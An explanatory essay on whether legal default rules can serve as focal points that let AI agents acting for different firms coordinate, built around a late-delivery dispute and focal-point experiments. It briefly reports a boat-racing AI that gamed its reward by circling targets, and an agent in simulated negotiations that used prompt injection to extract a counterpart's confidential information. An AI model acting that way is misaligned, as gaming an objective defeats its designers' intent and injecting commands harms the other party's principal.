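# Law as a shared focal point for economies of AI agents

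## The problem: AI agents that must deal with strangers

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as making purchases or contracts, with little step-by-step human direction. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal. When agents with different principals trade, each has to predict what the other will do, though they may have no history together and no reason to wish each other well. Several scholars, most prominently the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argue that law and legal institutions can supply the shared expectations that such dealings need. In their view, a legal rule works partly as a focal point, an outcome that stands out, so that each party expects the others to expect it. The idea comes from research on human bargaining and legal systems. It is still unclear whether it applies to AI agents and, if it does, how much obedience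 to law it would justify.

### A late delivery

A retailer's purchasing agent has ordered 10,000 garden chairs from a supplier's sales agent at an agreed price, for delivery on 1 May. In April a storm closes the port on the delivery route. The chairs arrive three weeks late, and the retailer loses $30,000 of spring profit. Neither firm is at fault, and the contract has no term on who bears such a loss. The purchasing agent can demand $30,000 off the price or pay in full, and the sales agent can grant or refuse the reduction.

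Suppose that a standoff, with the invoice unpaid and lawyers involved, would cost each firm $40,000, counting the retailer's missed sales. If the sales agent expects the purchasing agent to hold out, the supplier does best to grant the reduction, because it would lose $30,000 instead of $40,000. If it expects the purchasing agent to back down, the supplier does best to refuse. The purchasing agent faces the same choice from the other side. Neither agent can work out its best move from the facts of the shipment, because that move depends on what the other will do, and the other is trying to make the same prediction.

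Better instructions from the owners would not solve the problem. The retailer may have told its agent to buy cheaply and keep good suppliers, and the supplier may have told its agent to protect margins and keep good customers. Such instructions rank the outcomes for one firm and contain no information about the other. An order never to concede helps only if the other owner has not given the same order; if both have, the agents reach the standoff immediately. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a general version of this problem. A principal often gains by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than the principal, and an owner can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences far more freely than a human negotiator's. They warn that if every owner does this, the result can be a race to the bottom that destroys the gains the parties were bargaining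 over.

In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The late delivery has two obvious equilibria. In one, the purchasing agent insists and the sales agent concedes, and in the other, they do the reverse. A *coordination problem* is a situation with several equilibria, in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The dispute over the chairs is a coordination problem in which the firms' interests partly conflict, since each prefers the settlement in which the other pays, though both want to avoid the standoff.

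Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two agents can both know something without it being common knowledge. Suppose both agents have on file the trade custom that sellers absorb port delays, but the sales agent does not know whether the purchasing agent has it. The sales agent may then still refuse the reduction, hoping that the purchasing agent is unaware of the custom and will pay.

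### Gaps in contracts and in instructions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why a better contract would only partly have solved the two agents' problem. The economist's ideal is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what each party receives for every action in every state of the world. Real parties cannot write one because they fail to imagine some events, drafting terms for others costs more than it is worth, and no court could verify some facts at a reasonable price.

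Parties also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or prefer to let a judge with better information decide later. Sometimes raising a subject would reveal a concern. A supplier that asks for a clause on port closures, for example, shows the buyer that it is worried about the port. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give their own example, similar to the chairs. An order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, at $200, looks complete, but the parties do not mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop.

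AI agents might narrow some of these gaps, since they can draft clauses at almost no cost. But this doesn't help with events that nobody foresaw or that no court can check.

The objective a designer gives an AI system has the same problem. When OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to score highly by circling through the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for gaps in contracts almost one for one with reasons for gaps in objectives, and conclude that misspecified objectives are routine and largely unavoidable. Hadfield and Koh extend the point to agents that shop for people, because nobody can spell out in advance what they would choose from every possible set of goods. So the late-delivery case has three gaps, one in the contract and one in each of the two owners' instructions.

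People cope with such gaps by looking outside the contract. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and someone later leaves a vase in her path. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. The worker walks around it, although her contract has no term about vases. She expects that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing her job, or getting a bad reputation. Courts and custom add implied terms to her contract. The contract also protects her, since no one would interpret it as requiring her to finish the job after her employer had locked her out. Both sides know all this when they sign. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people are willing to enter incomplete contracts because they expect a neutral process, one they can reason through beforehand, to fill any gaps.

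The law can supply the missing term through a *default rule*, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise. For the chairs, a default rule might place losses from port closures on the seller. That would settle who bears the loss without the agents having to negotiate it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer the extension to AI as a conjecture and a research programme, not a working system. They want an agent that can predict how the surrounding community would judge an act. They consider loading the community's norms into a machine as impossible as writing the complete contract, because norms shift so much with context. For example, if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients. They concede that damages and lost business, which discipline the human worker, seem hard to apply to an AI system, and suggest that designers instead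 have the system count a predicted judgment of wrongdoing as a loss.

The chairs example adds a difficulty to the vase example because the purchasing agent and the sales agent serve firms that want opposite terms. The worker in the vase example has one employer, so a sensible guess about what people would condemn is enough to guide her. If the two agents make sensible guesses that differ, they will still reach a standoff. They have to fill the gap in the same way, and each has to expect the other to do so.

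### How far agents already trade with other firms' agents

Very little commerce in late 2026 looks like the late-delivery case. Most agents in live use are shoppers' assistants that buy from ordinary online stores, and even these are a tiny part of the market. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing New York Times figures, reports that agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of every kind over the same days of 2025, about two thousand times as much. Link carries only part of Stripe's agent business, but a broader estimate is also small. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain & Co. that agents account for 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions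 and 0.2% of their value.

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which counts orders across one company's network of merchants, puts agents' orders in that week at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Much of that increase must reflect how few such orders there were in 2025. Agents' competence is also uneven. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that when Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

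Trade between businesses is closer to the example of the chairs. Vertice (2026), a procurement-software company, claims that its agent has conducted more than 4,000 live negotiations over software purchases worth a total of $500 million. These figures are the company's own, and they describe only an agent for the buyer. The sellers may not have used AI agents.

The pilots are narrower. The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes a buyer's agent that logs on to suppliers' payment portals and pays invoices the buyer has already approved, so it has nothing to bargain over. The Paypers' *Visa and Lianlian complete first B2B agentic transaction* describes another pilot, in which an agent bought a single product sample within limits the business had set beforehand.

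The best-documented case of AI agents bargaining with each other over real goods is a trial inside the AI developer Anthropic. Its *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. The agents wrote the listings, haggled and closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to their owners. The same item fetched $2.68 more on average when the stronger of two Claude models sold it, in a market where the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once the analysis allowed for higher asking prices. But in a later experiment with books, agents told to be ruthless did a little better than the rest, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which draws on the Financial Times.

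Neither trial tested what happens when a situation arises that the contract doesn't cover. In *Project Deal*, the parties were colleagues who handed over the goods in person, so a shipment could hardly be lost, and one developer had made all the agents. Strangers can be less cooperative. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 simulated negotiations between AI agents. NDTV Profit reports that in one of them, an agent tried to extract confidential information from its counterpart by prompt injection, which means planting text that another system will treat as a command.

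Anthropic concluded from its trial that the legal frameworks for AI models transacting on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", and it has since asked law firms for advice on negotiating norms for agents whose users' interests conflict. Hadfield and Koh make the narrower and more defensible claim that markets already rest on the law of property, contract and agency, but that its institutions were designed for humans.

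The remaining evidence consists of forecasts. Vertice, which has a product to sell, cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that AI agents will be intermediaries in 90% of business purchasing by 2028. PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* surveyed 60 decision-makers at American merchants, who on average expected agents to complete 13% of digital sales within two years. Predictions about bargaining between firms' agents are vaguer. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) predicts that buyers' and suppliers' agents will "eventually" negotiate the timing of payments, though fixed 30-day terms still dominate. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast agent economy to emerge without anyone having designed it, with negotiations too fast for people to supervise. If negotiations became that fast, the problem of the chairs would get worse,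 because owners who might have settled the loss by telephone would learn of it only after their agents had settled it or failed to agree.

Each firm writes its own terms for visiting agents. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, on the grounds that it breached Amazon's conditions of use, while Walmart plans to admit it within limits, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*. Target's terms treat whatever a shopper's agent buys as authorised by the shopper. An agent therefore faces different rules about who is responsible as it moves from store to store.

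### Two questions about law

Law might do better, because it applies to both firms and both can look it up. Whether it can give humans and AI agents common expectations is a factual question. In the chairs example, would a published default rule lead both agents to the same settlement, with each expecting the other to follow it? If so, there is also a question of justification, which is whether the rule's usefulness in coordinating people and agents gives AI agents a reason to defer to law whatever its content.

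A *content-independent reason* to follow a rule comes from the rule's being in force, not from the merits of its content. The sales agent has such a reason if it grants the reduction because both sides expect the seller-pays rule to govern. If a buyer-pays rule were in force instead, the agent would have an equal reason to refuse. *Deference to law* means acting on a legal rule because it is law, even when the agent or its principal judges another rule better. The supplier's managers may think the buyer should pay because the buyer chose the port, but an agent that defers still grants the reduction. Other considerations can outweigh a content-independent reason, so showing that one exists is not enough to establish a case for deference.

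People also give other reasons for following law, but the coordination argument does not rest on them. One is that the law is wise. A seller-pays rule, for example, might lower costs for everyone because sellers can insure against port closures more cheaply than buyers. This reason depends on the rule's content, and it fails if sellers cannot insure more cheaply. Another is that the law is democratic. Citizens or their representatives made it by a fair procedure, so a firm or its agent should not override them. Like coordination, this reason is largely independent of the rule's content, but it depends on who made the rule and how, whereas coordination depends on whether the parties expect one another to follow it.

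A law can be sensible, democratically made or useful for coordination without being all three. A sensible statute that a parliament passed last week doesn't help traders coordinate if none of them has heard of it. A clumsy rule that a port authority imposed without consulting anyone may coordinate shippers very well if they all rely on it. Most laws that traders meet have some mixture of the three qualities, so it is easy to think coordination justifies a law when the justification really comes from the law's good sense or democratic origin. To find out what coordination alone can justify, one has to look at laws that are neither wise nor democratically made.

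## How a public rule can coordinate without force

A rule can coordinate people who see no merit in it and face no penalty for breaking it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why this works among humans in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the legal scholar Richard McAdams later applied the idea to human law.

### Schelling's focal points

Schelling asked people in New Haven where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City on a certain day if the two hadn't agreed on a place or time. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) reports that more than half named Grand Central Station and almost everyone named noon. Many other places would have worked as well, but Grand Central stood out, and each person could expect the other to see that it did. Later experiments by Mehta and colleagues suggest that people who want to match reason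 about what the other person will find obvious, rather than simply picking whatever comes to mind.

In the New York question, both people want the same thing. Schelling thought that focal points also work in what he called *mixed-motive games*, coordination problems in which interests partly conflict, like the one over the chairs. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) gives an example. Two people win money if they name the same whole number without communicating. One gets $100 for a match on an odd number and $99 for a match on an even one, and the other's prizes are reversed. Most people name the number one. The player who prefers even numbers should name it too, because a likely $99 is better than a slim chance of $100. The same reasoning can hold if that player gets only $10 for a match on one, though how far it holds is a question for experiments.

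A third party can also create a focal point. If a department store puts up a sign telling lost shoppers to meet at the fountain, a separated couple has a reason to go there, even if they have never thought about the store's authority over them. In Schelling's harder case, the traffic light at a busy crossing has failed and a passer-by steps in to direct the cars. Every driver wants to go first, but a driver who is waved to a halt can see that the driver on the other road has seen the signal too, and so has good reason to expect that driver to go. Stopping is then the better choice, even for a driver who resents the passer-by's interference.

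### McAdams's theory of law

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) argues that lawmakers, like the passer-by, can coordinate people without force. Suppose a country has no convention about which side of the road to drive on, and its government announces "drive on the right" without threatening anyone. Drivers will tend to keep right because each expects the others to. McAdams grants that drivers would eventually settle on a side without any government, but an announcement speeds this up and can also move people away from an existing convention.

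The theory rests on three claims. Disputes that contain an element of coordination are common; a message from a third party can steer people in such disputes, even if it changes nobody's payoffs; and law is an unusually public message.

The claim that coordination is common goes against a habit among legal scholars, who usually use the prisoner's dilemma instead. *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma* (McAdams 2008) counted more than 3,000 law-review publications that mention it. In the standard story, a prosecutor holds two suspects apart. If neither confesses, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves three. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves five years. Each suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, so the game has a single equilibrium and neither needs to predict the other's choice. McAdams's earlier article turns the story into a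 coordination problem by changing the prosecutor's offer so that the suspects go free if they give the same alibi and go to prison if they don't. They want the same outcome, but they may still end up in prison because there are many alibis they could choose.

In most real disputes, the parties' interests are less aligned than those of the suspects searching for an alibi. But a dispute still involves some coordination whenever both sides regard the same outcome as the worst. Two neighbours may both want the strip of land between their houses, yet each may prefer losing it to fighting over it. The same is true of a smoker and a non-smoker who both dread a shouting match, or two firms that would each lose more in court than the sum in dispute.

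McAdams and Nadler find a coordination problem even in some repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Villagers around a bay may all see that they must fish less. They could limit the number of boats, the catch per boat or the days at sea, and each villager may favour a different limit. Until they settle on one, nobody can say who is cheating.

McAdams and Nadler argue for the claim about publicity but have not tested it. They argue that governments publicise many laws, that lawmakers' messages stand out because people often regard lawmakers as legitimate, and that officials can earn a reputation for correctly predicting what people will do. They compare lawmaking to the public rituals that the political scientist Michael Chwe describes as ways of creating common knowledge. They concede that private individuals and organisations can also create focal points.

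### The late delivery as a Hawk/Dove game

The dispute over the chairs fits a standard mixed-motive game called Hawk/Dove, or Chicken. Each side either insists (Hawk) or yields (Dove). McAdams and Nadler used the payoffs below in their first experiment. In each cell, the purchasing agent's payoff comes first.

| | Sales agent yields | Sales agent insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent yields** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
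| **Purchasing agent insists** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

In the chairs example, one point is worth $15,000, and a firm that bears the whole $30,000 loss scores 0. If one agent insists and the other yields, the one that insists saves its firm $30,000, or 2 points. If both are willing to yield, the firms split the loss and each scores 1. A standoff scores −1, which means it costs each firm $45,000, slightly more than the $40,000 assumed so far.

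Suppose first that no rule or custom covers the case. Let *p* be the probability that the sales agent insists. If the purchasing agent also insists, its expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 2 − 3*p*. If it yields, its expected payoff is 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half. The game is symmetric, so in one equilibrium each agent insists at random half the time. Game theorists call this a *mixed equilibrium*. The agents then reach a standoff in a quarter of all disputes, and each firm earns 0.5 points on average.

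Now suppose the seller-pays default rule is public and in force. Under this rule, the purchasing agent should insist and the sales agent should yield. If each expects the other to follow the rule, neither gains by departing from it. The sales agent would get −1 instead of 0 by insisting, and the purchasing agent would get 1 instead of 2 by yielding. The rule is therefore self-enforcing, even without a court or fine.

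The supplier gets 0 under the rule, less than the 0.5 it could expect without one. A firm that buys half the time and sells half the time averages 1 point under the rule, twice what it would earn without one. A firm that only sells averages 0, so it would have good reason to lobby against the rule. But as long as it expects buyers to insist, it still does best to yield.

A rule requiring both agents to yield would not be self-enforcing in this game, although it looks fairer and would also give each firm 1 point. An agent that expected the other to yield would insist and collect 2.

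This assumes that each agent is sure the other will follow the rule. Suppose instead that the sales agent thinks the purchasing agent will insist, as the rule assigns, with probability *r*. Yielding then earns the supplier 1 − *r* on average and insisting earns 2 − 3*r*, so yielding is better only if *r* is greater than one half. Likewise, if the purchasing agent thinks the sales agent will yield with probability *r*, insisting earns 3*r* − 1 on average and yielding earns *r*, so insisting is better only if *r* is greater than one half. Each agent therefore does better by following the rule only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to follow it.

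The figure of one half depends on the cost of a standoff. At the original $40,000, the sales agent should yield only if it thinks the purchasing agent is at least 60% likely to insist, and the purchasing agent should insist if it thinks the sales agent is at least 40% likely to yield. If a standoff cost $75,000, these thresholds would be 25% for the sales agent and 75% for the purchasing agent. A more expensive standoff therefore makes the side that the rule disfavours more willing to yield, but it also means that the favoured side must be more confident of the other's yielding before it insists.

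Passing the threshold is also far from enough to get the full benefit. Suppose, with McAdams and Nadler's payoffs, that each agent independently takes its assigned role 65% of the time. They reach a standoff whenever the purchasing agent follows the rule and the sales agent does not, which happens in 0.65 × 0.35, or about 23%, of disputes, compared with 25% without a rule. The average payoff rises only from 0.5 to about 0.55 points. If each agent takes its role 90% of the time, standoffs fall to 9% and the average payoff rises to 0.82.

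### A spinner, a leader and a quiz

The theory is hard to test by watching people obey real laws, because most laws come with penalties and some claim to legitimacy. McAdams and Nadler therefore began with a game that did not mention law. In it, 103 undergraduates played Hawk/Dove for the payoffs in the table, counted in dollars. Each player met a different anonymous opponent in each of about nine rounds. The materials called the moves 1 and 2 instead of "Hawk" and "Dove".

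One group played without any message. For a second group, an experimenter spun a spinner in full view before each round, and it pointed to one of the two equilibria. In the other two groups, a student "leader" wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The experimenters chose one set of leaders by drawing tickets and the other by a quiz on a recent state election. They secretly gave the leaders their messages, in the same order as the spinner's results, so that only the source of the message differed. The experimenters told everyone they were free to ignore the message.

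Without a message, players chose what would have been the recommended move 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. They followed the spinner 65% of the time, leaders chosen by ticket 74%, and leaders chosen by quiz 76%. Each of these rates differed from the no-message rate by a statistically significant amount. The spinner result is the most telling because it led people to accept the worse side of a bargain even though everyone could see that its advice was random and nobody could think it wise or legitimate.

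A human speaker seems to have had more influence than the spinner, but the evidence for this is weaker. Leaders chosen by quiz had significantly more influence than the spinner, but the difference between the spinner and leaders chosen by ticket could have been due to chance. The two kinds of leader hardly differed in influence, and each condition had only two sessions of 10 to 14 people.

Players were about 14 percentage points less likely to follow a recommendation to insist than one to yield. That caution tends to prevent standoffs, so the 23% clash rate calculated above for 65% compliance probably overstates how often players clashed when the spinner made the recommendation. The messages had about the same effect in both directions, as a coordinating signal should.

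It is less clear how the spinner worked. Players may have expected their opponents to follow it, as Schelling's theory requires, or it may just have made them think of one move first. McAdams and Nadler think expectations are the likelier explanation, because players' earnings depended on what their opponents did, but their experiment could not separate the two.

After the game, players rated the fairness of their opponents' choices on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3 when the opponent had followed the recommendation and 4.5 when the opponent had not. Players considered yielding fair whether or not the message had recommended it, but they considered insisting fair only when it had. McAdams and Nadler suggest that people may come to feel bound by a rule merely because others expect them to follow it. If so, people's respect for law could come partly from its success in coordinating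 them.

### A cat and a contract

In their 2008 experiments, McAdams and Nadler added law to the disputes they presented. Because people might follow a law out of respect for it, they presented each dispute in two versions, a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma. Respect for law should have some effect in both, but a focal point can matter only in the coordination game, because the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium. Any extra effect of law in the coordination game would therefore be evidence that law works as a focal point.

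In the first dispute, participants imagined that someone had stolen their kitten and that a stranger, Morgan, had innocently bought it at a market. A neutral neighbour was holding the cat, and each claimant had to decide whether to insist or give in without knowing the other's choice. Half the participants read that an old court decision made Morgan the owner, and the other half read that no court had settled the point. All read that the police and courts would do nothing.

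In the Hawk/Dove version, if both claimants insisted, the cat went to a distant shelter that might kill it, an outcome the experimenters valued at −$200 for each claimant. In the prisoner's dilemma version, if both insisted, the cat went to a responsible owner far away, which was worth $50 to each, so insisting was the better choice whatever the other claimant did.

Of the 361 people whose answers counted, 44% of those playing Hawk/Dove insisted when there was no law and 27% when the law favoured Morgan. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 66% and 64%. McAdams predicted this pattern, but the difference in the law's effect between the two games was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). McAdams and Nadler attribute this to a lack of statistical power, so the cat experiment alone is suggestive at best. The law had almost no effect on the 97 participants who said they had chosen according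 to what was deserved. Most of them insisted, whatever the law and whatever might happen to the cat.

In one experiment, ninety-two law students imagined that they had agreed with another party on every term of a commercial contract except what a party in breach would owe. The student wanted compensation for out-of-pocket losses, and the other side wanted compensation for lost profits. Each side had to write a final proposal separately, and there would be no contract unless the proposals matched. Some students read that the law supplied a default rule, lost profits, for contracts that left the matter open. The rule had no force here, since neither side wanted to leave it open. It could only help each side guess what the other would propose.

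In the coordination version, where both sides preferred a contract on the other's terms to no contract, 72% of students insisted on their own remedy without the default rule and 42% did with it. In the prisoner's dilemma version, where each side preferred no contract to the other's terms, the figures were 90% and 78%, a difference that could have been chance. This time the gap between the two games was statistically significant. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a default rule can settle a commercial disagreement by shaping expectations. However, the participants were a small sample of law students who had no money at stake and may take default rules more seriously than traders do.

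### An announced penalty

In *Expressive Law*, Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter (2001) simulated a law with a penalty too small to deter anyone. They told some groups of players that choosing "Left" carried a 10% chance of a penalty. According to McAdams and Nadler, the penalty was 200 cents, but Bohnet and Cooter also raised the ordinary payoff for Left by 20 cents, which cancelled the expected loss.

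The announcement had no effect in a prisoner's dilemma or a "crowding game", two games in which each player has one best move whatever the others do. But in a coordination game with several equilibria, behaviour jumped from one equilibrium to another, and the later version of *Expressive Law* (2003) specifies that the new equilibrium was better for everyone. The announcement had a stronger effect when fewer players had to change their behaviour to tip the whole group.

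McAdams and Nadler point out that this was an easier test than theirs, because all the players preferred the same equilibrium and nobody had to accept a loss. The players failed to reach it only because they didn't trust one another to try. The word "penalty" may also have shamed some players, and cautious ones may have disliked a small chance of a large fine more than they liked a guaranteed 20 cents. Neither explanation easily explains why the other two games showed no effect, since shame and caution should have moved at least some players there as well.

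Both research programmes indicate that people follow a signal with no force behind it when their best choice depends on what others will do, and mostly ignore it otherwise. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. McAdams and Nadler cite a study of the International Court of Justice, which has no police to enforce its decisions. The study, by Tom Ginsburg and McAdams, found that states were most likely to comply in disputes that required coordination.

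### Cheating that pays

A focal point helps parties choose among existing equilibria, but it cannot create one. The dispute over the chairs stops being a coordination problem if a standoff costs each firm only $20,000. Conceding to an agent that insists costs $30,000, so insisting is now the better reply, and it is also the better reply to an agent that yields. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents insist and each firm loses $20,000, although splitting the loss would have cost them only $15,000 each. A default rule that only announces who should pay doesn't change these costs, so the sales agent has no reason to follow it.

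Many wrongs that worry traders are of this kind. A supplier that expects nobody to notice gains by filling an order with cheaper wood, whatever the buyer does. Telling both firms that the law requires oak does not remove the temptation, but penalties can, whether they come from a court or from traders who boycott a cheat. McAdams and Nadler themselves assume that sanctions and legitimacy usually explain more of people's obedience than focal points do. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, goes further in *The Force of Law* (2015) and attributes most obedience to coercion. The economist Eric Rasmusen, comparing the two accounts, agrees that coercion seems to dominate but thinks a considerable portion of law has other uses, including coordination.

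An experiment by Tyran and Feld appears to show a law changing behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma even though its penalty was too small to make compliance profitable. They asked groups of three to contribute to a common fund, and in some groups anyone who held back faced a deduction. Contributions were three times as high as without the deduction when the players had voted for it themselves, but there was no such increase when the experimenters imposed it.

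McAdams and Nadler interpret this as coordination after all. Some people like to contribute if others do, so for them the game has more than one equilibrium. A vote for the deduction shows that the voter probably means to contribute. On that reading, a game's payoffs depend on what the players care about as well as on the money. A rule may coordinate people who value fair dealing but have no effect on those who care only about profit.

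### Signals that people miss or read differently

McAdams and Nadler say that even in a true coordination problem, law works as a focal point only if people know of it, understand it the same way and see no stronger focal point.

People often fail the first of these tests. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, cites research showing that even people with reason to know a legal rule often don't, and that they tend to assume the law is whatever they think it should be. In a dispute, that assumption is worse than ignorance, because a buyer and a seller who each think fairness favours them may both feel sure that the law does too and insist on their own position.

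A rule can also be well known but too vague to coordinate anyone. Suppose the default rule makes the seller bear losses from "avoidable" delays. The purchasing agent may argue that the seller could have used another port, and the sales agent may reply that no other port had room. Each can insist that the other side bear the loss while sincerely claiming to follow the rule.

A new law most often competes with the practice it was meant to replace. If non-smokers have always given way to smokers, both will expect this to continue, whatever a new ordinance requires. McAdams and Nadler think this helps explain why some rights exist only on paper. When both sides dread a lawsuit, the holder of the new right may not dare to insist on it, and the other side knows this. A social movement that leads people to expect the right's holders to stand firm may then do more than the statute to make the right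 effective.

Nadler mentions that in 2009 a Google self-driving car could not get through a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to halt completely, while they kept inching forward to gain an advantage, as drivers often do. The car applied the law correctly but wrongly predicted what the other drivers would do.

### Group identity

Nadler mainly criticizes the theory for treating people too much as separate individuals. In her view, they usually respond to law as members of groups, and care more about what their own group approves of than about what most people approve of. In Turkey, where the law requires seatbelts, believing that "people who are important to me" approved of wearing one predicted whether people did, while believing that seatbelts save lives did not. Some American gun owners see gun laws as an attack on their way of life, and gun sales rise when they expect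 new restrictions. Some parents refuse legally required vaccinations because the people around them approve of refusing.

These examples weaken the focal point theory less than they weaken McAdams's other argument, that people learn from laws about risks and about what others approve of. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate are not mainly trying to match a stranger's choice. Nadler accepts that drivers obey stop signs largely to avoid a collision, whatever group they belong to. She also notes that people rarely feel strongly about a rule, and that much of law is routine and raises no moral question for them. Most rules about late deliveries are of this routine kind.

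Two larger experiments on law and social norms partly support Nadler, though neither tested coordination. Lane and Nosenzo (2019), in *Law and Norms*, tested about 800 people in Britain and China, using laws with a numerical cut-off, such as speed limits. They found that laws often, but not always, change what people regard as acceptable. As Lane and colleagues (2023) explain, a norm that arose independently of the law would be unlikely to distinguish sharply between driving just below a limit and just above it, so a sharp change at the limit suggests that the law caused it. Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, ran a similar experiment with about 4,000 people and found little evidence that the effect differs by gender or race. That is some evidence against a strong version of Nadler's view, though gender and race are much broader categories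 than the close-knit groups she means.

Her most relevant example for commerce concerns contracts that change hands. A firm can usually transfer its rights under a contract to another firm, and the party that made the promise still has the same legal duty. But in experiments by Wilkinson-Ryan, people were more willing to break the contract once the rights had passed to someone they had never dealt with. They felt they had made their promise to the original party. So the same rule can produce different behaviour depending on who the other party is, even in an area of law that isn't politically contentious.

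In the chairs example, the two firms may fail to coordinate if they come from trades with different habits. A sales agent from a trade in which buyers normally bear the cost of port delays may know the seller-pays rule and still doubt that the purchasing agent will insist on it. If the sales agent thinks the purchasing agent is less than 50% likely to insist, its best move under McAdams and Nadler's payoffs is to refuse the reduction.

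## Law as a shared classification of wrongs

If no court will penalise a supplier that swaps oak for cheaper wood, other traders may punish it by refusing to deal with it. But they have to coordinate, because a boycott costs each trader some business and hurts the supplier only if enough of them join. Each trader therefore has to predict whether the others will also treat the swap as an offence.

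*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast 2011; final model published 2012) builds a theory of law on this problem. It uses the term *classification institution* for whatever gives a group a single shared answer about which acts are punishable. A supreme court, the elders of a village or a merchants' guild can serve as one, and the institution doesn't need the power to punish anyone itself.

McAdams was mainly concerned with how law coordinates the parties to a dispute, such as the two firms arguing over late chairs, while Hadfield and Weingast are concerned with how it coordinates bystanders who might punish a wrongdoer. Matching expectations are enough to coordinate the players in McAdams's games. A boycotter, however, gives up a profitable purchase, so it needs a reason to join even when it knows exactly which acts the others condemn. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the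 Rule of Law*, complain that most other accounts of law don't explain why anyone would join in punishing, and instead assume either a government that is already strong enough to punish or people who already like to follow rules.

### Punishing a wrong done to someone else

*Third-party punishment* is penalising someone for a wrong done to another person. Anthropologists have found it in many societies that have no police. The Pathan hill tribes of Afghanistan ostracise people who break norms, and the Ju/'hoansi of Namibia criticise and mock them. In laboratory experiments in many countries, people have paid to penalise players who broke a norm.

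It is hard to explain why self-interested people would punish wrongdoers, since everyone benefits when punishment deters wrongdoing, including those who leave the punishing to others. Some economists think people punish cheats out of anger. Others have built models in which the group also punishes anyone who fails to punish, anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on.

Weingast had used the second approach in an earlier model with Paul Milgrom and Douglass North. *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (Almendares, 2025) describes that model as starting from a situation without effective enforcement, with the commercial law of medieval European traders as its example. Hadfield and Weingast reject two features of such models. The models rely on an endless chain of punishments, and Hadfield and Weingast find it hard to give traders any independent reason to carry it out.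 The models also assume that everybody agrees on what counts as cheating.

### Two buyers and a seller

In their own model, two buyers, A and B, each order goods from the same seller in every period and pay in advance. In the chair example, each retailer places one order a month. Occasionally the seller gets a chance to perform badly. For simplicity, Hadfield and Weingast assume that doing so saves the seller the whole cost of the order and leaves the buyer with nothing of value.

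Each buyer has its own view of what counts as a wrongful delivery, and outsiders cannot readily work out what that view is. A retailer with a large warehouse might hardly notice if chairs arrive three days late, while one that keeps no stock might lose its customers. A buyer's view can also change as its business changes. Everyone can see what the supplier delivered, but they may disagree about whether the delivery broke the contract.

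No state or private agency can make the supplier pay. The buyers cannot meet to plan a boycott, and each decides alone whether to skip next month's order. But a third-party institution classifies deliveries as wrongful or not, and all three firms can consult it for free.

Let *P* be the price of an order, *c* the supplier's cost of filling it properly, and δ the value today of a dollar earned next month. Cheating one buyer saves *c*. If one buyer then stays away for a month, the supplier loses a profit of *P* − *c*, which is worth δ(*P* − *c*) today. If both stay away, it loses twice that. Hadfield and Weingast look at the case in which cheating is worth one lost customer but not two:

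δ*P*/(1 + δ) < *c* < 2δ*P*/(1 + 2δ)

If the price is $100 and δ is 0.9, the condition holds for any cost between about $47.40 and $64.30. At a cost of $55, the supplier loses 0.9 × $45, or $40.50, for each customer who leaves. Cheating saves it $55, so it will cheat if only one customer would leave, but not if both would, because it would then lose $81.

So a cheated buyer needs the other buyer's help. Complaining isn't enough to get it, because the other buyer can't tell whether the complaint is justified by a standard they share. The supplier, meanwhile, can't tell which deliveries will set off a boycott. A public classification solves both problems if all three firms expect the buyers to act on it.

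### Why a buyer joins

B has no sympathy for A in this model, so it needs another reason to give up a month's business over chairs that A ordered. Hadfield and Weingast argue that B joins to show the supplier and A that it still supports the arrangement, which also protects B.

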